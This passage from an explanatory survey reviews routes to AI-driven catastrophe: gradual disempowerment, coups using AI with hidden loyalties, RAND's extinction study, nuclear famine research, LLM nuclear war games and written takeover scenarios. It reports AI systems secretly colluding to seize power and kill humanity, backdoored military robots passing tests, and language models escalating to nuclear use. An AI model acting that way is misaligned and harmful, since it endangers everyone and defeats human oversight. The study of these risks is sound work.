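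Kasirzadeh's scenario takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda make it hard to agree on facts. Criminals have linked hacked household devices into networks that can attack infrastructure, and people who assume they are being watched keep their opinions to themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. AI systems in healthcare and communications begin to fail, and earlier propaganda makes people unwilling to cooperate on repairs. With governments absorbed in crises at home, regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

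In this route, war is a late consequence of the breakdown. A treaty that prevented the final wars would leave the blackouts, the unemployment and the distrust in place.

The scenario's weak point is its claim that the collapse would be permanent. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the rapid spread and economic effects of COVID-19 showed. That explains why a collapse might reach everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world economy recovered from COVID-19. The scenario therefore makes a global catastrophe easier to imagine than an irreversible collapse. Extinction would need a further cause, such as one of the pathogens that private laboratories in the scenario engineer with AI. Kasirzadeh accepts that the hypothesis still needs testing, and suggests running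 simulations and looking for early signs that a society is losing its ability to recover.

### Rule by a few people with AI

A small group could also take control deliberately, using AI that obeys it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, notes that anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. AI that surpassed human experts could do both jobs, so one person might be able to seize power, even in an established democracy. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects the most likely to attempt a coup.

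AI could help a small group seize power in three ways. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build in secret loyalties, so that military robots passed their security tests but later obeyed someone else. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves. In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson says plotters might subvert an existing army or build a private one. An elected leader might instead use AI to dismantle checks and balances, which could happen without violence.

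Such a regime would enslave people if its human rulers used AI systems to monitor them, police them and force them to work or serve. As under AI rulers, the economic reason for forced labour would disappear once machines could do all the work.

Loyal machines would remove the threats of mutiny and desertion, which are common in dictatorships, and would make an uprising much harder. Rulers would still grow old, quarrel over the succession and have foreign enemies. To become permanent, the regime would need AI systems that enforced the same rules under each successor, and it would have to control or deter every other state. The argument that AI could enable coups is therefore better support for the claim that a tyranny could begin than for the claim that it would never end.

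The seizure of power could start a civil war if part of the army resisted, and a later attempt to conquer rival states could be far deadlier. Human rulers would presumably want to survive, so extinction is more likely to come from their AI. They would have trusted it with their weapons and dismissed the people who might have kept it in check, so it could easily take over from them if it turned out to be misaligned.

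AI systems that answer to a president personally could make the president a dictator, but loyalty to an institution is also risky. If the systems answer to "the state", officials may end up approving decisions that none of them can change, which is the political side of gradual disempowerment.

### Voting, owning and resisting

A good objection to the claim that people would become poor is that if they own the AI systems, the profits should go to them, and they can hire AI advisers to invest as skilfully as anyone. Duvenaud accepts that people might go on collecting a small rent forever, but doubts that owners who neither produced anything nor understood the machine economy would keep their property once that economy was thousands of times larger. Ownership depends on the state enforcing it, and it matters more to people without wages, because a worker who loses all their savings can still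 earn a living.

Voters could also demand limits on automation. Duvenaud expects every party to promise them and none to deliver, because a country that slowed down would fall behind its competitors. This argument depends on international rivalry, so an enforceable agreement between the main powers would weaken it considerably. *Memetic Capture* (2026) raises the harder problem that AI could change the culture, which shapes what people want. People may then not feel that they have lost anything, and would have no reason to vote against the change. But that reasoning could discredit almost any change of opinion. Without some way to tell manipulation from persuasion, someone could cite voters' contentment as evidence of capture and their anger as evidence of harm.

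Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. The feedback loops in their accounts only make matters worse, whereas real societies also react against what harms them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

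This is a strong reason to doubt that humans would lose control as smoothly as the scenarios describe, but a weaker reason for optimism. Jedlička expects the resistance to divide society into people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced, and thinks organised conflict between them is plausible. Resistance could therefore make gradual disempowerment violent instead of stopping it.

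### When delegation becomes surrender

People constantly delegate without losing power. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice can still choose another surgeon. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach, who has power over the players but doesn't disempower them. The coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit.

Critics of gradual disempowerment add that AI systems that did what people wanted would warn them that they were losing control, and would return it on request. They conclude that the convincing versions of the scenario require either misaligned AI or a few people taking power from the rest. Defenders answer that competition can lead people to a result that none of them wants. Suppose two firms both prefer human managers, but either would go bankrupt if it kept them while its rival switched to AI. Both will switch, and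 obedient AI will carry out the decision. The leaders who could coordinate to stop this might also accept a deal that keeps them rich for life and leaves everything to their AI when they die. Much therefore depends on how well people can coordinate, and advice from AI might help them do it better.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, suggests that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working without AI because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. Most important work would then drift away from those values, although every user had chosen to use the tool.

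The term "disempowerment" is vague. Bales notes that on some accounts, AI systems dominate people as soon as they have the illegitimate ability to control them, even if they never use it. A peaceful world with very capable AI might then already count as disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki use a stricter test, under which people are disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence. People could fail that test and still hold formal authority, since a parliament could keep its legal powers long after it had stopped affecting anything.

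Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the decline in human influence with measures such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much popular culture people still create. These figures could show a trend but not the point at which human influence becomes too small. People may still firmly control a company in which AI makes 90% of the decisions if they can reverse any of those decisions, but they may have lost control if nobody understands the other 10%.

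### What historical analogies can support

Kulveit and colleagues rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their people because they needed taxes and soldiers. They add that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic rule and became democracies about two generations later. By contrast, the governments of rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, can ignore citizens who pay little tax.

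*Position* overstates this comparison by listing Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Many Saudis have little political influence but a fairly high standard of living, which looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A government's source of income seems to matter, but so do its existing institutions.

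Duvenaud compares future humans to kings who became figureheads and to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats are a fair example of owners losing ground without losing a war, but the kings are a poor example of quiet decline. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, James II fled an invasion, and French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI. Later monarchs who gave up power knew what had happened to those who refused.

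These cases support the modest claim that groups can lose influence when others stop depending on them, sometimes while still holding property and titles. They can't show how far the process would go with AI, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and the people who displaced the aristocrats were human too. Past resistance is a limited guide for the same reason. The Luddites failed to stop the machines, and although British workers later won the vote and better pay, the factories still needed them at the time.

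## Physical studies of whether a catastrophe could kill everyone

An AI system trying to kill everyone would need a means of killing more than eight billion people on six continents and thousands of islands, including some who grow their own food and seldom meet strangers. Physical studies of the possible means estimate how much harm a war, a disease or a change in climate could do, and how many people would survive.

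### RAND's study of extinction by AI

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They didn't count the collapse of society as extinction, and they considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

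This approach avoids putting a probability on extinction. Vermeer doubted that such forecasts, which often fall between 0 and 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failed scenarios could not prove it, because the team might have missed one that works.

The team examined three cases, beginning with nuclear weapons. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, a cooling of the climate that smoke from burning cities might cause. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out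 humanity* (2025) quotes the team's verdict that there was "no plausible way" for AI to overcome these constraints. That verdict covers only extinction, and the team also described ways AI could help start a nuclear war, such as deceiving the people who decide whether to launch.

The team could not rule out human extinction from pathogens or determine whether it was likely. They thought engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone they infected. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them after the pandemic had killed most of the workers who kept its power stations and data centres running.

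The third case was malicious geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to do harm. Speeding up ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, the clearest physical route to extinction among the cases. They called this only "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" because they couldn't say what AI would contribute, which was less clear here than in the other cases.

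In all three cases, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, and that even one with all four would find the task immensely difficult. Vermeer still thought it plausible that somebody would create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. The last requirement is Cotra's self-sufficiency, so estimates of when an AI could meet it depend on the same disputed questions about robots and chip factories.

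The first requirement is the most open to dispute. RAND's team held that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, but Soares and Greenblatt think an AI's industry could kill everyone as a side effect. RAND's conclusion is reasonable for the cases the team studied, but those did not include an industry that covers the planet. The geoengineering case also gives Soares some support. If enough of certain gases would make Earth uninhabitable, an AI indifferent to the climate might release that much without intending the result.

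### From 99.99% to everyone

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, so even an extreme catastrophe may fall far short of extinction. The table gives the number of survivors at several death rates, starting from a population of 8.3 billion.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 12% | 7.3 billion |
| 60% | 3.3 billion |
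| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.99994% | About 5,000 |

The figure of 830,000 assumes that the disease reaches everybody. If it missed 1% of the world and killed 99.99% of the rest, about 84 million people would survive, nearly all of them people it had missed. They would also be better off than the other survivors. An island that the disease had missed would still have its families, doctors and fishing boats, while a city of a million that it had reached would have about a hundred survivors, most of them strangers to each other.

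Several disasters together could kill more people than any one of them. The Sociable quotes RAND's observation that a capable adversary might combine methods, and that a collapse would leave even a viable surviving population more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. If three disasters each spared a random 1% of people, only about 8,300 would survive all three. The true number would probably be much higher, because people in remote places with their own food would tend to survive each disaster. Still, separate findings that each method would fail to kill everyone don't settle what a combination could do.

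### Unknown weapons and an AI already in control

A worst-case calculation is most useful as an upper limit. If some people would survive the launch of every warhead, some would also survive the launch of half of them, whether a human or an AI gave the order. But the limit applies to present arsenals, and an AI that controlled factories could build more warheads. *Extinction of the human species* notes that future breakthroughs may also bring more devastating weapons, and nobody can calculate how many people would survive a weapon that hasn't been thought of yet. This makes RAND's result less certain, but it doesn't support any particular probability of extinction.

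The Existential Risk Observatory raised this objection and a second one, that those who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone they mean to rule. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 7,800 people in the country. An AI might likewise gain control after killing relatively few people, and could then kill the rest at whatever pace it chose.

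In the discussion, one reader objected that this changed the question. The reader argued that an AI in control would still have a limited set of tools, and that control would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. RAND had deliberately asked a narrow question, the reader added, and its critics should offer a concrete example. The answer was that a ruler with complete power over people can do whatever it wants with them, and that past genocides needed only simple technology. The Dutch case supports that answer, since the Germans and their collaborators deported and murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews during the occupation.

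Time matters because an AI could repeatedly search for survivors. Suppose a thousand isolated communities survive a catastrophe, and an AI finds and destroys 99% of them, leaving ten. If a second search is as thorough as the first, the expected number left is 0.1. The second search would probably find a smaller share, because the remaining communities would tend to be the hardest to find, but the AI could keep searching for centuries. Estimates based on natural disasters leave out this danger because an asteroid doesn't search for survivors.

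The Observatory's objection is therefore a strong reason not to use RAND's study to judge the danger after a takeover. It does little to weaken the study's result for a war that the AI has not yet won, in which people can still hide, repair things and fight back. After a takeover, extinction would also depend more on the AI's motives, since an AI with complete control would no longer need to kill anyone to win.

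### Famine after a nuclear war

An earlier RAND report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), was less reassuring about nuclear war. Willis and colleagues reviewed research on six hazards for the US government and wrote that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that severe ecological damage could result in human extinction. They were summarising the gravest consequences described in the literature, whereas Vermeer's team tried to work out whether anyone could cause human extinction with existing weapons.

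Estimates of the death toll from nuclear war range from zero to the population of the Earth, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon at Stanford in October 2026. Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill up to ten times as many as the explosions.

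Most of those later deaths would come from hunger. Burning cities produce soot, and if it rises above the weather, where rain can't wash it out, it blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere in *Global food insecurity and famine*. In the largest, a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, more than 5 billion people would die of hunger, according to Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*. More than 75% of the world's people would be starving within two years. CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022) reports that eating livestock feed and wasting less food would help very little in the larger wars.

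At today's population, five billion deaths would leave about 3.3 billion people alive. The harm would be uneven. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a study of food supply in a New Zealand city, uses estimates from Xia and colleagues in which the country's crop yields fall to either 92% or 39% of normal, depending on the amount of soot. New Zealand normally exports much of its food, so many people there could probably eat even at the lower figure.

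The estimate of 5 billion deaths depends on what people do after the war. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a survey for a United Nations panel, notes that Xia and colleagues assume that the food trade ends and people adapt little. A 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues instead assumes that trade continues and people adapt quickly and on a large scale, and finds that the world could prevent many, and perhaps all, of these deaths. Jehn thinks the main difficulty is maintaining trade and cooperation, and that almost nobody has studied how to do this after a nuclear war. Governments restricted rice exports during a much smaller crisis in 2007 and 2008.

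Other effects could make the famine worse. A shortage of fertiliser and pesticides could cut farm output by up to 70%, and some of that loss would add to the losses from cold. Deeper frost would disrupt water supplies across much of the Northern Hemisphere. In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, NTI warns that even a "limited" exchange could spread failures through food, water, power and trade far from the explosions. Damage to the ozone layer would kill far fewer people than hunger. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia.

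The biggest scientific dispute is over how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot there would cool the planet. Scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross argues that the weapons laboratories have an institutional interest in the answer. Jehn points out that outsiders can't easily check the data and code behind some of these laboratories' results, but also that critics consider the assumptions of Robock's group too pessimistic, and that many of the alarming studies use the same underlying climate simulations. Those studies are therefore not independent confirmations of one another. Estimates of how much of a modern city would burn vary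 so widely that nuclear winter looks impossible under some and guaranteed under others.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed this research without running new models and reached no overall estimate. Its committee stressed that uncertainty accumulates at each step, from the number of detonations through fires, smoke and climate to crops and society. If five estimates are multiplied together and each could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction. The committee noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries have now, and that some assumed countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. The committee's own largest scenario has 2,000 detonations. Smaller arsenals and partial use are reasons to expect less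 soot than in the older studies, but the committee did not examine fallout, so its review cannot show that a war would be survivable.

Past volcanic eruptions provide a rough check on whether a sudden cooling of the climate could kill everyone. Willis and colleagues report that an eruption of the largest class happens about once every 15,000 years. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, so people with stone tools have probably survived about twenty of these eruptions, some of which must have cooled the climate. However, volcanic haze differs from soot, and we could only be here to study the record if no eruption had killed everyone.

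There is less evidence about the risk from AI than about volcanoes or asteroids. Willis and colleagues estimated that a large asteroid hits about once every 10 million years, a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per century. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century vary from negligible to more than 80%. Willis and colleagues gave no figure for AI because they found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling. They expected AI to amplify the dangers of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and thought it might also disempower people.

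### Surviving without farms

Most people who survived a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would still need farms. In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) considers a more extreme disaster, in which every crop on Earth dies at once and no one can grow more outdoors. Richards asks whether the United States, without trade, could produce enough food industrially before its reserves ran out.

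The reserves vary by month. In September, just before the main harvests, stored crops would last 617 days, stored animal products another 24, and meat from slaughtered livestock another 44, for a total of 685 days, or nearly two years. In December, stored crops alone would last almost 70 months. These figures assume strict rationing at 2,100 kilocalories a day, much less waste, and no use of edible crops for fuel or animal feed. Other countries would generally have less time. Jehn cites an estimate that the world stores about three quarters of a year's food.

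Growing crops under lamps would not fill the gap, because it would take nearly seven times as much electricity as the country produces. The most promising substitute Richards finds is edible bacteria that feed on natural gas. Companies already grow them for animal feed. Feeding the whole population this way would take about 16% of annual gas production, 6% of annual electricity consumption and $530 billion of new factories. Gas reserves could last more than five centuries. The bacteria don't provide complete nutrition. A disaster in September would leave little time to spare, so Richards recommends designing the factories in advance.

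This is good evidence that the loss of agriculture need not cause extinction. But Richards assumes that the disaster kills nobody directly and leaves industry intact, and says that a war would kill people and damage industry. In a nuclear war, the United States would probably lose many of the refineries, ports and power lines that the plan requires. An AI trying to starve people could also attack the new factories. And because Richards chose the United States as one of the countries most likely to succeed, its success would be little evidence that Bangladesh or Niger could do the same.

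### How few people could recover

Vermeer suggests that "a few thousand people" could eventually revive the species. So a world with 4,000 survivors might count as a survivable disaster in RAND's study but as extinction in a survey that sets the threshold at 5,000. Both numbers are better treated as rough guides than as measured thresholds.

A small population gradually loses genetic variety, which makes inherited disorders more common and adaptation harder. If a population has N breeding adults who pair at random, the standard formula for the share of variety that remains after t generations is

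(1 − 1 ÷ 2N)ᵗ

A group with 50 breeding adults loses about 10% of its genetic diversity in ten generations, while one with 2,500 loses about 0.2%. Inbreeding is therefore a minor danger for a few thousand people who live together or visit each other, but a serious one for the same number in scattered groups that never meet. A survival plan would need to bring such groups together as well as keep people alive.

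The number of survivors matters more because a small group can die out through bad luck. If 5,000 people increased by 1% a year, they would reach a million after about 530 years and 8.3 billion after about 1,440. If they also faced a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until they reached a million, they would have about a 41% chance of dying out first. With growth of only 0.1% a year, they would need about 5,300 years to reach a million, and at the same yearly risk they would almost certainly die out first. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the risk would probably fall as the survivors spread out. But they show why RAND's team worried about later catastrophes as well as the first.

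### Whether a collapse would last

Irreversible collapse is even harder to study than extinction. Large climate models take so much computing power that most simulations of nuclear winter stop after 15 to 20 years. They therefore provide almost no evidence about whether anyone would rebuild in the following centuries.

The simulations give some reason for hope. Temperatures reach their lowest point two or three years after the war, and the soot then gradually falls out of the air. The cooling could outlast the soot, though. The National Academies' committee found that the oceans might remain colder for decades, and that growing ice sheets, by reflecting more sunlight, might even bring on a long ice age. An ice age would be a severe obstacle to recovery, but people lived through the last one and began farming in several parts of the world after it ended. The heat-trapping gases in RAND's third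 case are more likely to be a permanent physical obstacle, since they could persist for thousands of years, but enough of them would cause extinction rather than just collapse.

Rebuilding would also depend on what had survived. Sienicki and Sienicki list preserved recovery capacity among the factors that determine how severe an AI catastrophe would be. Survivors could take steel and copper from the ruins and learn how a generator works from books in libraries. But earlier generations have already used up much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, so a second industrial revolution might be slower than the first. This is better evidence that recovery would take a long time than that it would never happen.

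An AI that survived the catastrophe would be a more convincing reason for collapse to last. Soot falls out of the air whether or not people are trying to rebuild, but an AI could destroy each new power station as people finished it. It could do so only if its own machines kept running without human workers. If they didn't, the attacks would eventually stop, and the survivors' chances would depend on their numbers, food and the climate, much as after a natural disaster.

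## War games, scenarios and incidents involving AI

AI could make the wars in the physical studies more or less likely to start. Nobody has yet fought a war in which AI made the main decisions, so the evidence comes from studies of military technology, war games played by AI models, and invented scenarios. Since July 2026 it has also included a real attack by AI agents acting together.

### Military AI as a risk factor

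In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) consider whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe by itself. They set a low threshold of a million deaths within a few years, spread over several regions. The forecasters' threshold of 10% of humanity is about 800 times higher. Even so, Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons will kill a million people soon.

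The price would not prevent it. They cite an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who supposes that a small killer drone costs $100, that half of the drones fail, and that delivering them doubles the cost. Killing 100,000 people would then cost

$100 × 2 × 2 × 100,000 = $40 million

which is slightly less than the price of one American Minuteman missile with three nuclear warheads. At the same rate, a million deaths would cost $400 million and take two million drones. Maas and colleagues thought so many drones would be hard to obtain, since a 2019 forecast had the world's armed forces buying only about 2,000 attack drones in ten years. That part of the argument has aged badly, because Ukraine alone has since bought small attack drones by the million. A better reason for doubt is that a state able to deliver two million drones past another country's defences could probably build nuclear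 weapons. Turchin, whom they also cite, thinks drone swarms could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a long global war, but are unlikely ever to threaten human existence.

Maas and colleagues consider AI much more dangerous when combined with nuclear weapons. The most obvious danger is giving a computer the authority to launch them. The Soviet Union came close to this with a system called Perimeter. When switched on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles with little human involvement if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Few governments now seem to want such a system. All nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

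AI could make nuclear war more likely even if humans keep control of nuclear launches. If it speeds up fighting, leaders will have less time to check whether a warning is real. Errors could also come from systems that have nothing to do with launching missiles, such as the power grid that supplies a command centre or the software that sorts intelligence reports. Hackers using AI might disable part of a warning network, and the country that runs it might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. A terrorist group could start a war this way between two countries that both wanted peace.

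Some of the danger comes from AI that works well. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attack because an enemy can't find them all. If cheap autonomous vessels could follow every submarine, a country might hope to destroy its rival's weapons in a first strike, and the rival would have a reason to fire early. The rival might also fire early if it wrongly believed that its submarines could be tracked.

*Global, selective, or both* (2026) describes AI weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. An American government commission argued that the United States couldn't give up autonomous weapons while its enemies kept them, an argument its enemies could also make. If even one country builds such weapons, the others have a reason to follow, so only a global agreement would prevent an arms race. Elias Carayannis and John Draper proposed a universal peace treaty in 2022, arguing that a superintelligence created in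 a world where war is normal might fight for one state's domination or for its own. Such a treaty would face the commitment problem in Fearon's model, because a state that gained a large lead in AI would have a reason to break it.

An AI might also arm itself. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a self-improving system would seek military power whatever its final goal, because a rival could otherwise stop it. They also expect a superintelligence built by a defence ministry to develop faster than others but to have distorted values. The case for arming is much weaker if a system has no rivals or can make reliable agreements with them.

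Writers usually class war as a risk factor because even a very large one would probably leave survivors. *Extinction of the human species* lists AI-assisted warfare among the routes to a global catastrophe, but describes loss of control of a highly capable AI as the scenario most directly linked to extinction. If, for example, military AI raised the chance of a major nuclear war this century from 10% to 15%, and one such war in fifty ended in extinction or irreversible collapse, AI would add 5 percentage points to the chance of a global catastrophe but only 0.1 points to the chance of an existential one. The second figure leaves out indirect effects. Governments at war, or expecting war, may stop cooperating on AI safety, deploy systems before testing them and build new kinds of weapon. These effects could well add more to existential risk than the fighting itself, but they are much harder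 to estimate.

### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. Payne based the two fictional countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

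In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither player could see the other's choice until both had moved. Simulated accidents sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one.

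At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would destroy cities and the enemy's main forces. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, once a final warning and once an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes, and each time an accident turned that step into all-out war.

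No player chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action anyone took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes, and after 18% of those that used nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its games. It would have looked cautious in a safety test without deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

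The rules of the game explain some of these results. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright, so making concessions made losing more likely. The instructions also encouraged conflict by describing one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and by telling some players that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne replies that the same instructions produced very different behaviour. For example, when GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. This shows that the rules didn't force the models to use nuclear weapons, although they rewarded models that were readier to do so.

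Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use with a simpler method. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, with no opponent and no winner, and asked them to recommend one of a few fixed options. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options were to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about escalation. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

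Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, but in Jensen and colleagues' study it almost never recommended nuclear use, like the other models tested there. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's study, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never recommended them in Jensen and colleagues' study.

Part of this gap comes from how the two studies count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and with two players that makes about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use during a game would be

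1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

A model that seems very restrained in single answers could therefore start a nuclear war in a large share of long crises. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and from the way each side's moves provoke the other. The two sides would also provoke each other in a real crisis, so Payne's design is more realistic in that respect. Jensen and colleagues' method is better for measuring how a model responds to a given question, because it involves far more answers and doesn't reward escalation.

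The models' answers were also unstable. Only 43% of the escalation questions got the same answer in all five runs, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once couldn't tell whether the answer was typical. Gemini was both the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and the most likely to recommend nuclear use. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser might take them into account.

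Neither study included human players. Both cite a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, though nuclear weapons weren't among the options. Without a human comparison, it is hard to say how much of the behaviour in Payne's games is specific to AI. People playing a game that rewarded escalation and had no real casualties might also use nuclear weapons more often than real leaders, who haven't used them in war since 1945. Payne notes that this record is short, and that nobody knows whether human restraint would survive a worse crisis than those of the past 80 years.

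The fixed answers are another limitation, because they can hide a compromise that a model would have suggested to a real government. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the options in a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed cooperation with conditions.

Both studies support the fairly narrow conclusion that leaders shouldn't rely on these models for advice about nuclear weapons. People may ignore such advice, so it wouldn't necessarily lead to war. The experiments also provide little evidence about conflict between AI and humans, because the models played national leaders with goals that the researchers had assigned, and had no interests of their own at stake.

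### Written scenarios

Unlike an experiment, a scenario can follow a conflict to its end. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes several scenarios in which humans use AI with disastrous results. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, tells one story of rapid AI progress with two endings. In the first, American and Chinese companies keep racing, and in the second, the leading American company slows down to make its AI safe.

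| Scenario | What happens | Ending | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 Second War (Martin) | China invades Taiwan, and both sides use drone swarms, engineered diseases and new nuclear weapons | Earth may be uninhabitable | A "drastic" fall in population, with no figure |
| Catalytic Conflict (Martin) | A Russian AI monitoring system raises a false alarm, and NATO attacks first | Survivors live among the ruins | Widespread, with no figure |
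| 2084 (Martin) | China gains a great lead in AI and conquers the world | Global totalitarian rule | No figure |
| *AI 2027*, race | American and Chinese AI systems secretly work together and release biological weapons | Extinction | Nearly everyone within hours, and drones kill the survivors |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Researchers align the leading AI, and the two countries avoid war | Humans survive, with a small committee in control of the AI | No mass deaths |

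In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the deadliest of these scenarios, the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty that both countries welcome, and use it to hand power to a successor that serves the AI systems rather than either country. Extinction in these scenarios therefore doesn't require a war between states, and preventing war wouldn't be enough to stop it. In the story, drones kill the people who survive a pandemic, which avoids RAND's objection that a pandemic would miss some communities.

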